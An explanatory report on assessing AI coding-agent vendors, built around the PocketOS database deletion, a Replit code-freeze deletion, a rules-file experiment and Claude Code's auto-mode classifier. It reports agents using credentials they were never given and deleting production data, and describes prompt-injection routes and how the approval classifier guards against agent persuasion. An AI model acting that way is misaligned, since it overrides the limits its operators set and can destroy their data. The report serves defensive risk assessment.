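# Vendor risk assessment for AI coding agents: permissions, enforcement, logs and incident terms

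## What a buyer of a coding agent has to assess

A coding agent is a software product that uses a language model to plan and carry out programming work. It reads a repository (a software project's files and history), edits files, runs commands and calls outside services. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to act on, an agent works in a loop. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes this loop as planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting until the work is complete or the agent needs human input.

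A buyer has to assess the actions a coding agent can take, because the agent nearly always acts with access that somebody already had. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* traces the root of the risk to coding agents running command-line tools with the same permissions as the user who started them.

### One task, from issue to branch

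Suppose a customer complains that invoices carry the wrong date. As is common, someone files an issue (a ticket in the project's tracker), and a developer tells the agent to fix it. The developer's laptop holds a copy of the repository, a login for GitHub, where the company keeps its code, and a file of tokens for the company's test systems.

The agent first reads the issue using the developer's login to the tracker. The text then goes to the model's provider along with some of the company's code. Anyone who can write in that issue can therefore attempt *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in content the agent reads in order to redirect it. An attacker could, for example, add a line to the bug report telling the agent to paste the project's tokens into its reply. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, lists error messages,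 dependency changelogs and fetched web pages as further routes. GitHub's documentation says that only people with write access to the repository can start Copilot cloud agent, that the agent never receives comments from anyone else, and that GitHub filters hidden characters out of the text it passes on. These measures limit the routes for prompt injection.

Next the agent edits the code, with the same file rights as the developer's account. The repository may contain a *written rule*, an instruction in a prompt or repository file that the model may or may not follow, such as "change only files in the billing folder". Anthropic says in its permissions documentation that such instructions shape what the model tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows. This matters because agents, as OWASP notes, routinely change files they weren't asked to change, including build configuration, and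 a reviewer looking for a date fix tends to miss the other edits.

The fix needs a date library, so the agent installs a package. Installation uses the laptop's network connection, and many packages run a script written by their author when they are installed, which briefly gives a stranger's code the developer's access. Vendors handle this step differently. In Codex's cloud version, OpenAI runs a setup phase that can download dependencies, then removes the configured secrets before the agent starts work. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the agent's own connection is off by default. GitHub leaves a connection open behind a firewall, with a default list of permitted hosts for downloading dependencies. If the agent finds halfway through that it needs another library, it could probably install it under GitHub's defaults, while under OpenAI's somebody would have to change the setup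 or the network setting.

The agent then runs the tests. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the developer first sees an *approval prompt*, a request that a person allow or refuse one action before it runs. The prompt shows the command `npm test`, asks "Do you want to proceed?" and includes an option to stop being asked about that command. Approving it runs the whole test suite, including code the agent has just written, and the suite can inherit every key and token in the developer's environment, whether or not the tests need them. If one of those tokens opens the production database, the tests can reach that database. A check inside the product is not enough to prevent this because, as NVIDIA's security team explains, the product can't monitor or control a process that an approved command starts. A *sandbox* can control that process by using the operating system, a container or a virtual machine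 to limit the files and networks a running command can reach. With a sandbox in place, the invoice tests could write only inside the project folder and could not connect to production.

Last, the agent pushes a branch (a separate line of changes) to GitHub with the developer's credential. An *enforced control* is a limit that holds whatever the agent's model decides, such as a server rule that refuses every direct push to the main branch. Copilot cloud agent has several enforced controls. It can push to only one branch, a person has to merge the result, and by default the automated build workflows wait until someone with write access approves them, which is useful because these workflows often hold the organisation's deployment secrets. Enforced controls can have exceptions, and a buyer should ask what they are. In the cloud sessions that Anthropic hosts, GitHub applies the repository's branch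 rules to whichever access the developer connected, so a rule that this access can bypass doesn't stop the agent's push. If an administrator connects a personal account, the agent also gets the administrator's exemption.

The agent's *permission scope* is everything it can read, change, run or contact with the access it has. For the invoice fix, that means the repository, the package registry, the test systems and every other repository the developer's login opens, although the task needed only a small part of this access.

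*Blast radius* is the most damage one wrong action could do, counting what it reaches and how long recovery takes. A bad branch wastes ten minutes of a reviewer's time, but a bad command against live data can do far more damage, as when a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* splits the risk into how likely a failure is and how much harm it could do. It reports that training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, while the possible harm keeps growing with the agent's access. It also says that a year earlier Anthropic's engineers would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that such access is now routine there.

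The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six government cyber security agencies from five countries, is much more cautious. It advises organisations never to grant agents broad or unrestricted access and to keep them to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this advice would rule out much of what companies buy coding agents to do. In both documents, access determines the size of the possible loss, but they differ on how much loss to accept. A buyer should be cautious about adopting Anthropic's answer, because Anthropic is running its own product and can easily consult the people who built it.

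### Who controls each part

The program that runs the model is called the harness. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines it as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools and produces effects outside itself. Anthropic uses the word more narrowly, for the model's instructions and guardrails. The invoice task depends on the harness and four other parts, and no single party controls all five.

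| Part | Its role in the invoice task | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Chooses each next step | The vendor, or another company that supplies the vendor |
| Harness | Passes on the issue, shows approval prompts, starts commands | The vendor writes it; the customer configures it; files in the repository can add settings |
| Place where commands run | The laptop, or a virtual machine | The customer for a laptop or self-hosted machine; the vendor for its own cloud |
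| Connectors and plugins | The link to the issue tracker | Whoever publishes them; the customer chooses which to allow |
| Systems the credentials reach | GitHub, the package registry, the test database | The customer and its other suppliers |

The harness deserves at least as much attention as the model, which buyers tend to ask about. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) compared the source code of eleven coding agents and found very different safety mechanisms. The smallest agent, a research program of about 100 lines, limits only cost and the number of steps. Codex combines policy rules, a second model that reviews approvals, and a sandbox for each of three operating systems. The same model would therefore work under quite different limits in each agent. Another of the eleven, OpenHands, can also run Claude Code, Codex or Google's Gemini CLI underneath itself, so one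 product may involve two harnesses from two suppliers.

The customer is responsible for configuring the harness. The main choice is the *permission mode*, which decides which actions run without a person being asked first. Administrators can set this and other options through *managed settings*, which individual developers cannot override. Keeping the defaults is also a choice, and vendors can change them. Anthropic's engineers once described Claude Code as asking for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's security documentation now lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions. In auto mode, a second model (an *action classifier*) allows or blocks actions in a person's place. An assessment based on the earlier default would now be out of date, so the buyer should record the version and permission mode along with the answer.

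Who has to supply the isolation depends on where the agent's commands run. In Anthropic's own cloud, each session gets a separate virtual machine, and the GitHub credential stays outside it. If the customer routes sessions to its own infrastructure, the customer is responsible for isolation, network limits and git credentials. A buyer can't reliably tell from the interface where commands run. For example, Claude Code's Remote Control feature puts a session in a web browser, but every command still runs on the developer's own machine, with no cloud machine or sandbox involved.

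Connectors bring in parties that may have no contract with the buyer. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to tools and data. Anthropic reviews connectors against its listing criteria before adding them to its directory, but it does not security-audit or manage any MCP server. In its guide to MCP, it tells customers to verify that they trust each server before connecting it. A connector on someone else's server can also change after the customer has approved it. For the invoice task, the buyer would want to know who runs the issue tracker connector and what else it can do.

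The customer has the most power over the last row of the table, because it can decide without the vendor's help which credentials the agent gets and which rules its own servers apply.

### Four causes of harm

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The first is overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such cases. In one, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches and it began deleting branches on the shared server. In another, an agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens it could use. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a case outside programming, in which an AI assistant asked to book gym classes removed another customer from a waiting list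 and could not undo it.

The second cause is an honest mistake, in which the agent misjudges how much its action will affect. For example, it might mistake a shared database for a test copy and reset it before running the invoice tests. The third cause is prompt injection, and the fourth is a misaligned model that pursues a goal of its own. The engineers wrote that they did not see a misaligned model in practice, but they were writing in the period of Claude Opus 4.6, and a buyer should not assume the same of later models without new evidence.

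The defence in all four cases on the list is to block the action, and this is the useful point for procurement. A buyer can check whether the agent holds a credential that lets it delete databases, even though it cannot predict whether a deletion would come from zeal, confusion, an attacker or something stranger.

The list leaves out misuse by the user, whether careless or malicious, which Anthropic's later article on containment adds. The six agencies give an example in which an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both.

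### What the usual questionnaire leaves out

A conventional software questionnaire covers where the vendor stores the customer's data, how the vendor encrypts it, which employees can read it and when the vendor deletes it. These questions address the harm that occurs when a vendor loses control of data the customer has given it, which is about the right focus for a hosted payroll system.

The form still covers part of a coding agent. Source code goes to the model's provider, sometimes with credentials in it, and the buyer should ask what happens to it there. But if the invoice tests wipe a live database, the damage happens inside the customer's own systems, through the customer's own credential. The vendor may have stored all the data correctly, and its true answers on the form would not have warned anyone. Certificates can leave the same gap. Anthropic points customers to its SOC 2 report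 and ISO 27001 certificate, two standard kinds of security assurance, on the same page where it warns that a shell command the user approves can write anywhere the user's account can.

Another weakness of the form is that it describes the vendor, while much of the risk depends on how the agent is deployed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that privileges "directly determine the level of risk" that agents introduce. The same product can run in a disposable virtual machine with a token for one repository, or on an administrator's laptop with keys to production, and the vendor's answers about storage will be identical.

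Buyers can assess coding agents without a separate discipline of AI procurement. The same agencies want organisations to handle agents within their existing security frameworks, and most companies already know how to vet a contractor who will get a laptop and a login. OWASP compares the potential damage from a compromised agent with full developer permissions to that from a compromised developer workstation. The questions for a vendor are similar to those a company would ask about the contractor. What may the agent do with its access? What stops it when the model selects a bad action? What record remains of the commands it ran and the approvals people gave? What does the vendor owe the customer after an incident?

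## The PocketOS database deletion: credentials, written rules and blast radius

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted its production database on Railway, a cloud hosting company. No attacker was involved, and nobody had asked for a deletion.

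PocketOS's founder and Railway each published an account within days. They agree on most of what the agent did but disagree about the token it used and the state of the backups. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that Cursor became Grok Build in November and kept its agent harness, so a buyer may now be offered much the same product under the new name.

### From the login error to the recovery

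According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, the disk that holds a database. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it also authorised every other operation in Railway's API, the interface programs use to control Railway.

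The agent sent a single request to delete a volume, identified by a string of letters and digits that belonged to the production database. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. Crane says this took nine seconds. The deletion also removed the volume's backups, and the newest backup PocketOS could still restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

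Most accounts of the incident mention 30 hours, and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* calls it a 30-hour outage. In Crane's post, 30 hours is the time between the deletion and his writing, when Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. By then PocketOS was running again from the old backup, with a three-month gap in its records.

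*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the missing data came back on Sunday 26 April, so PocketOS was without it for about two days. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) dates Crane's announcement to 27 April, probably because of time zones, and describes the data as restored "apparently in full". The OECD's AI-generated summary does not mention the recovery.

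Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the backups 30 minutes after he connected with Crane. Reaching someone who could solve the problem therefore took most of the two days. It isn't clear why it took so long. Crane says he alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes and quotes a reply from him, but later in the same post complains that Cooper has not responded.

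### The dispute over the token and the backups

Crane wrote that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists four kinds of access. An account token gives access to everything the user has. A workspace token gives access to one workspace. A project token gives access to one project and can be limited to one environment, such as staging. The fourth kind, OAuth, lets an outside application act with permissions the user has specifically granted. PocketOS had an account token. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the right choice obvious.

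Crane was wrong that tokens could not be limited by environment, but his criticism is partly right because none of the three tokens on Abdelwahab's list is limited to one kind of operation. Managing the domains of a live service presumably requires access to production, so a project token for PocketOS's production environment might have been able to manage domains and also delete the volume. A buyer who asks only whether a provider offers "scoped tokens" could truthfully be told yes without learning that the tokens can't be limited to one kind of operation.

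Crane quotes Railway's documentation as saying that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made the backups look unavailable in the interface, and that Railway also keeps off-site disaster copies for every customer. But PocketOS could not see those copies or restore from them, so until Railway stepped in, its newest usable backup was three months old.

Railway already had a safeguard against this kind of accident, but it applied only to volumes deleted through the dashboard. Railway waited 48 hours before destroying that data, while deletions through the API were immediate and permanent. Railway staff knew about this difference, which an employee explains in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on the company's support forum about another customer's volume. That volume was deleted on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS lost its own.

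### What Railway and Cursor changed

Within days, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API and also began delaying the deletion of backups. In its 1 May release notes, Railway (2026) gave the PocketOS deletion as the reason, without naming the company. The delay was still in force in August. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), a customer asks Railway to remove an unwanted volume sooner, and Railway replies automatically that nobody can shorten the delay. An agent with a powerful token therefore shouldn't be able to skip it either.

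Railway has done less to limit agents' initial access. Its hosted connector for agents uses short-lived tokens and lets the user choose which projects to share. However, Railway's *Changelog #0306* (September 2026) introduced a command that connects agents through the developer's existing login, and its setup page for coding agents shows the agent reporting that it is "signed in as you". Unless Railway limits what that login permits, the agent can do whatever the developer can.

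Abdelwahab also writes that Railway's built-in agent stages every destructive operation for the user to review. However, one customer, johanstivenrengifo, reports in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* that they asked the agent to analyse a connection error and it instead deleted a database and its disk. This is a single unconfirmed forum post, but it's a good reason to ask for a demonstration of the review step.

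Cursor seems to have made no public statement in the days after the deletion. Tom's Hardware found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, and ABC News asked both companies for comment but did not report an answer. Crane points out that Cursor's documentation had advertised guardrails to stop commands that could alter or destroy production environments.

Cursor later released Auto-review, a permission mode in which a classifier judges calls that aren't on an approved list and can't run in a sandbox. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak say the mode is the default for new users and blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. They don't mention PocketOS, but their tests included invented cases in which an agent touches production data. They don't publish a false-negative rate, the figure a buyer would need.

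Cursor's forum announcement, *Auto-review Run Mode*, describes the feature as "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", which is more candid than the old marketing. The product documentation describes it similarly, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a third-party log of changes to the documentation. A buyer should therefore look for the security boundary elsewhere.

### Who could have prevented the loss

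Cooper described the cause as a "rogue customer AI" using a fully permissioned token and an old API route that lacked the delay. Crane blames both Cursor and Railway, but Railway more. Each plays down his own company's part. The table assigns each failure to whoever could have fixed it beforehand.

| Failure | Who could have fixed it | Position since then |
|---|---|---|
| The agent used a credential that nobody had given it for the task | Agent vendor: Cursor, with Anthropic as model supplier | Auto-review may catch this; Cursor doesn't promise that it will |
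| An account-wide token sat in a file the agent could read | Customer | Still the customer's job |
| Creating the token gave no clear warning of its power | Infrastructure provider: Railway | Railway said it would look at the design again |
| The API deleted production data at once | Railway | 48-hour delay |
| The backups vanished from view along with the volume | Railway | Railway delays their deletion too |
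| PocketOS had no recent backup outside Railway | Customer | Still the customer's job |
| Recovery took two days to begin | Railway | No published recovery time in either company's account |

If PocketOS could have added only one control before that Friday, a better model would have been a poor choice. Crane stresses that PocketOS was already paying for the flagship model, and newer models make similar mistakes. In July, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production environment for a test one and destroyed a database, and that backups saved only part of the data.

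An approval prompt might have prevented the deletion. Crane doesn't say whether PocketOS had set Cursor to ask before running commands. A prompt would have shown the developer a request to delete a volume, but nothing in the volume's identifier indicated that it held production data. A developer who believed the agent was working in staging could easily have approved the request.

Keeping the token out of the agent's reach would have stopped this deletion, provided the agent found no other token like it. PocketOS could have done that without help from either vendor, for example by running the agent in a container that held only a staging credential. But someone has to know the token is there and what it can do. Crane writes that PocketOS would never have stored the token had it known what the token could do.

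The best single safeguard is a delay on API deletions, because it depends on the fewest other things going right. It works regardless of which token the agent finds or how the model reasons, and Railway had already built it for the dashboard. The service might still have gone down for a while, but PocketOS could have reversed the deletion on its own.

The delay only helps if somebody notices the deletion within 48 hours, and it doesn't protect against a command that empties a database's tables but leaves the volume in place. To recover from that, a customer needs a recent backup that the agent's credentials can't change or delete. Railway now offers a restore to an earlier point in time, which creates a separate copy and leaves the original unchanged.

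### Why a better-worded rule is not enough

PocketOS had also given its agent written rules. After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain itself, and it listed the rules it had broken. Many news reports called this a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that such text comes from patterns in training data and the conversation so far, and that agents can be sycophantic. A model tends to write an apology when an angry user asks what it did wrong. The text is poor evidence of why the agent acted, so a buyer shouldn't accept similar text as a vendor's account of an incident.

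The agent's main rule forbids destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user asks for them. Git tracks changes to code, and a request to Railway's API is not a git command, so an agent that followed the rule exactly could still have deleted the volume. There was apparently also a rule against guessing, but that is hard to apply when an agent doesn't detect that it is guessing.

Replit's coding agent had a much clearer instruction and broke it. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of a community for software companies, was testing the agent and had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody should change the live system. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live company database despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

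PocketOS's rule had a gap that better wording would have helped to close. Lemkin's instruction had no such gap, but he lacked an enforced control, such as a read-only database login during the freeze. Replit was better placed than Cursor to provide such a control because it supplied the platform as well as the agent.

### A controlled test of a rules file

Two incidents can't show how often agents break rules, because cases where agents obey them usually go unreported. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tried to measure this with four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. He published his hypotheses and analysis code before the experiment, which makes it hard to pick a flattering result afterwards.

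Dhuri wrote a 278-word rules file like those teams put in a repository. The agents worked with that file, with no file, or with a neutral file of about the same length that contained no checkable rules. He switched off every product's approval prompts to measure the effect of the file alone.

Three of the agents (all but Gemini CLI) also faced four temptations, for which Dhuri added a relevant rule to the file. In one, which closely resembles the PocketOS case, the agent's own credential has expired or is for the wrong environment, a powerful token sits in a file the task doesn't need, and the documentation describes a destructive administrative route. In another, the service rejects a request and the documentation includes an older route marked "do not use". In the third, the agent reads an instruction to send its token somewhere. In the last, a file recommends an unknown package.

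For the three temptations that involved a network service, Dhuri built a gate, a filter between the agent and the service that blocks and logs any request on a fixed list. The gate contains no language model, so it is an enforced control. The service was a mock, and no real data was at risk.

| Instructions | Gate | Runs with a forbidden request | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file | On | 3 of 45 | Gate blocked every request |
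| Rules file | On | 2 of 45 | Gate blocked every request |
| Neutral file | Off | 7 of 45 | Requests reached the service, which refused them in 3 runs |
| No file | Off | Not run | |
| Rules file | Off | Not run | |

With the gate in place, agents tried to send forbidden requests in 5 of 90 steps, and the gate blocked all 11 requests. OpenCode made all five attempts and accounted for six of the seven ungated runs. It is unclear from the study whether the cause was OpenCode's harness or its DeepSeek model.

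The two rows are empty because of an error in Dhuri's run script, which he found in November, after the experiment was over. He had planned to run the agents with no file and with the rules file, each with and without the gate, but the script ran them only with the gate. The study therefore doesn't show whether a rules file reduces how often an agent crosses an ungated boundary, which was the main thing he wanted to know about these boundaries.

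Comparing 5 in 90 with 7 in 45 doesn't isolate the gate's effect, because those runs also had different instructions. Each temptation had only 15 runs per condition, fewer than the 20 Dhuri had set as the minimum for reaching any verdict, and the difference between three attempts and two is too small to be meaningful.

Claude Code and Codex CLI made no forbidden requests in their 60 gated steps. That is encouraging, but 60 steps are too few to show that the true rate is very low. If the steps are treated as independent, the result rules out only rates above about one in twenty, at 95% confidence. A rate of one in twenty would be unacceptable for a company whose agents face such a situation every day if the forbidden action were deleting its database.

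Written rules may help, though five runs per condition are too few to be sure. In the test that resembles PocketOS, OpenCode used the powerful token in all five runs without a rules file. With a rule against using credentials it had not been given for the task, it tried to use the token in only one run of five. In that run, it sent seven requests to the destructive route, all of which the gate blocked, and only afterwards cited the rule that such calls need a second person's confirmation.

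The file also lowered Codex CLI's score on ordinary programming tasks, which Dhuri didn't expect. The score on his hidden tests fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it. One line required a safeguard against processing the same request twice. Codex CLI added it to parts of the program where the task didn't call for it, and the tests failed. The other three agents interpreted the line more loosely and lost less than 2.5 points. As Dhuri says, Codex CLI's interpretation was defensible. A customer who writes a rule can't be sure how each agent will interpret it, or whether the agent's next version will interpret it the same way.

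The gate blocks only the requests that somebody has listed in advance. PocketOS would have had to think of blocking volume deletions even though it believed its API token worked only for domains. Written rules serve a different purpose. They may make a bad action less likely, and they are easy to write, so a buyer should expect to see some. But they don't limit the damage when the agent ignores or misreads them, so a buyer should give a vendor no credit for them when estimating blast radius.

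### How to measure blast radius

PocketOS would probably have described its agent's blast radius as the staging environment, because the agent was working there. The actual blast radius depended on a token in an unrelated file. A company can find such tokens before an agent does by making an inventory of credentials, which might take an afternoon for a single developer's machine.

1. **List every credential the agent can reach.** Log in as the account that runs the agent and search its files, environment variables, saved command-line logins and connectors. Include credentials that have nothing to do with the agent's work. This is easy to get wrong even for someone who is thinking about security. Dhuri isolated his agents in containers and still left four companies' API keys in their environment by mistake, and one agent printed all four.
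2. **Find the worst single call each credential allows.** Use the provider's list of permissions and ignore the credential's name and original purpose. Where the documentation is vague, create a throwaway project and try the deletion there.
3. **Record whether that call can be undone, and by whom.** Check the interface the agent would use. At Railway in April, the correct answer for the dashboard was wrong for the API.
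4. **Record how long recovery takes.** Count the time to notice the damage, the time to reach someone who can repair it and the time for the repair itself. Note separately how old the newest usable backup is, since a quick restore of old data still loses everything entered since.

The deployment's blast radius is the worst entry in the list, and averaging the entries would hide it. The table applies the method to PocketOS and to two simpler credentials. The recovery times for those two are illustrative, and a real inventory should use times measured in a test.

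| Credential within reach | Worst single call | Can it be undone? | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS's account token, April 2026 | Delete the production volume | Yes, but only by Railway | About two days, including 30 minutes for the restore |
| The same token with the 48-hour delay | Delete the production volume | Yes, by the customer, within 48 hours | Unknown until the customer tests it |
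| A token for the staging environment only | Delete the staging volume | Yes, by reloading test data | An hour |
| A GitHub login exempt from branch rules | Overwrite the main branch | Yes, from another developer's copy | An hour, if someone notices quickly |

The list also shows what to fix first. Replacing PocketOS's account token with a staging one would have moved its deployment from the first row to the third, at no cost and without contacting either vendor. The method counts only single calls, so it will understate the harm from an agent that takes several damaging actions in a row. It is still a reasonable place to start, because a single call was enough to delete PocketOS's database.

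Inventories go out of date. On 21 October, after an unrelated attack, Railway invalidated every user session and token (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026, *Incident Report*). Every customer who automated anything on Railway then had to create new tokens, and could again give them too much access. A buyer should repeat the inventory after any such event and whenever the agent gets a new connector. The inventory's worst entry also helps determine the deployment's risk tier.

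### Questions about credentials and destructive actions

Buyers should put the questions about tokens, deletion and recovery to the company that hosts their data as well as to the agent vendor. A buyer who asked only the agent vendor would have missed most of what went wrong at PocketOS.

| Question | Evidence to request | Inadequate answer |
|---|---|---|
| If the agent's login fails, what stops it from using another credential it finds? | A test with a dummy token planted in an unrelated file, and the log showing whether the agent read or used it | "The agent only uses the access it needs." |
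| Which limits would still hold if the model ignored every instruction? | A list of enforced controls, and a demonstration in which a server or sandbox refuses a forbidden call | "Our system prompt prohibits destructive commands." |
| Can we limit a token to particular operations as well as to one project or environment? | The permissions of each token type, and a deletion attempt that fails with a token made for another purpose | "We support scoped tokens." |
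| Which actions take effect immediately and can't be undone through the API, the command line or a connector? | A list for each interface, and a test volume deleted and restored through the API | "Deleted data is recoverable for 48 hours." |
| If the agent deletes our data on a Friday afternoon, who can restore it, and how soon? | The record of a timed restore, and an emergency contact who can authorise one at a weekend | "We maintain disaster backups." |

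## Claude Code's auto mode: who approves an action

A person reading an approval prompt might have stopped the PocketOS deletion. In Claude Code, a second model, used as a classifier, now decides by default whether to approve an action. Anthropic has published the classifier's error rates, and two groups of outside researchers have tested it, so a buyer can compare the vendor's figures with independent ones.

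### What each permission mode allows

Claude Code has six permission modes. The table summarises Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

| Mode | What runs without a person's approval | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files | Claude Code asks |
| Accept edits | Reading and editing project files, and common file commands such as `mv` and `rm` inside the project | Claude Code asks |
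| Plan | Reading, and exploratory commands that the classifier allows | Edits wait until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Reading and editing project files, and anything else the classifier allows | Claude Code blocks them and the agent tries another way |
| Don't ask | Reading project files, and actions the customer has approved in advance | Claude Code refuses |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | Claude Code asks about a few, such as deleting the home directory |

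Administrators and developers can adjust these modes with rules for particular tools or commands. An allow rule lets a matching action run without a prompt, an ask rule forces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the action.

Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match, even if a later rule is more specific. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) gives the example of a setup that denies every command starting with `aws` but allows `aws s3 ls`, which only lists stored files. Claude Code blocks that command too. A company that wants to permit it has to write narrower deny rules, because a deny rule can't have exceptions.

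The rules can be in the developer's own settings, in the repository or in managed settings. Managed settings take precedence over the other two and over command-line options. A repository's settings can't start a session in auto or bypass mode, so a stranger's project can't switch off the prompts on a developer's machine. Soldani notes that a mod, an extension whose code runs inside Claude Code, can override deny rules for an individual account on an unmanaged machine, but not where the company has managed settings or a Team or Enterprise login.

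A deny rule matches the text of a command, so a different command with the same effect may still run unless a sandbox or a credential with narrower permissions prevents it.

Administrators can also write rules for the classifier in plain English, for example to forbid changes to production infrastructure files. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* divides these rules into hard blocks, which apply whatever the developer says, and soft blocks, which a developer can override by asking for the exact action or adding a personal exception. Anthropic describes this arrangement as "not a hard policy boundary" and recommends a deny rule in managed settings for anything that must never run.

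The plain-English rules are also easy to misconfigure. If an administrator adds a soft block but leaves out the marker `$defaults`, the new list replaces the built-in one, and the classifier loses its rules against force pushes, production deployments and many other actions. A buyer should run `claude auto-mode config` to see the rules in force.

### How the default changed in 2026

Auto mode became available to Team customers as a trial on 24 March, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) dates its general release to 10 July. New sessions started in Manual mode by default until 14 August, when auto mode became the default on Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise and API customers kept Manual mode as their default at first so that their administrators could review the change. Auto mode was the default on every plan by 12 November, when Soldani checked the documentation, and Anthropic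 still described it that way later that month.

| Type of session | Default in late September | Default in late November |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal or VS Code on Pro, Max or Team | Auto | Auto |
| Terminal or VS Code on Enterprise or with an API key | Manual | Auto |
| Terminal or VS Code through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud | Manual | Auto, if the model supports it |
| Scripts run with `claude -p`, and programs built on the Agent SDK | Manual | Manual |

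Sessions also start in Manual mode if the organisation uses Anthropic's HIPAA configuration for health data, or if any settings file disables auto mode. In scripts and Agent SDK programs there may be nobody to ask, so Claude Code refuses any call that needs approval unless the customer has provided another way to approve it.

The newer default came with version 2.1.283, so two developers on the same Enterprise plan can start in different modes if one hasn't updated. The JetBrains plugin uses the same default as the terminal. Anthropic announced on 22 October that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team the following week, and promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing their default. A buyer should start a new session in each interface its developers use and check which mode it shows.

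An administrator can set a different starting mode in managed settings, but developers can still switch modes. In Manual mode, some prompts include an option to approve the command and move the session to auto mode. The only way to remove the choice is to set `disableAutoMode`.

A changed default should trigger a new assessment. A company that recorded in July that "a person approves every command" may have had no such control by November, even if it changed nothing itself. The features behind the name "auto mode" changed too:

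- In March, the classifier's default rules blocked direct pushes to the main branch. They now allow ordinary pushes to any branch of the repository except those whose names suggest deployment, such as `production`.
- The default classifier model was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and is now Claude Sonnet 5, so the error rates from March belong to an older system.
- In March, Claude Code ended an unattended run after repeated blocks. It now refuses the blocked action and lets the run continue.

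A buyer can't reassess the product at every release. Soldani counts 63 notes about release-specific behaviour across roughly 160 releases. It's more practical to agree in advance which changes call for a reassessment: a new starting mode, a new classifier model, or a change in which actions the classifier reviews or blocks.

### What happens to an action in auto mode

Suppose the agent is fixing the invoice dates again, this time in auto mode. Claude Code first applies the permission rules. If the developer has allowed `npm test`, the tests run without a classifier check. Broader allow rules, such as one that permits any Python command, don't apply in auto mode because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.

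Claude Code next allows file reads and edits inside the project folder, so the agent can rewrite the billing code without any review at that point. Anthropic's reason is that developers can review project edits through version control. Edits to some files, including git's own data and Claude Code's settings, still go to the classifier.

Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and calls to connectors. Installing a library that the project already lists as a dependency should pass. The default rules block, for example, bulk deletion of cloud storage and removal of any data-holding resource that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. That last rule would cover a deletion like the one at PocketOS if the classifier applied it correctly.

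The check begins with a quick filter, in which the model answers only yes or no and has instructions to err on the side of blocking. If the filter flags the action, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning before it decides. In Anthropic's March tests, the quick filter alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of real dangerous ones. Adding the slower review cut the wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. The slower review can only release actions that the filter has flagged, so it reduces interruptions but also lets more dangerous actions through.

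The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's `CLAUDE.md` instructions and the agent's actions, apart from simple lookups. Claude Code withholds the agent's explanations because a claim that the user had already approved a deletion, for example, could persuade the classifier to allow it. It also withholds the results of commands and the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker could have planted instructions. A separate check scans that material for prompt injection and adds a warning before the agent reads it.

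Anthropic also tried giving the classifier the agent's messages and the results, but it did worse on the set of real dangerous actions. The classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions when it received only the actions, but it also blocked things the user had plainly asked for. In the chosen design, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't distinguish an ID the agent found in a list of the user's jobs from one it made up.

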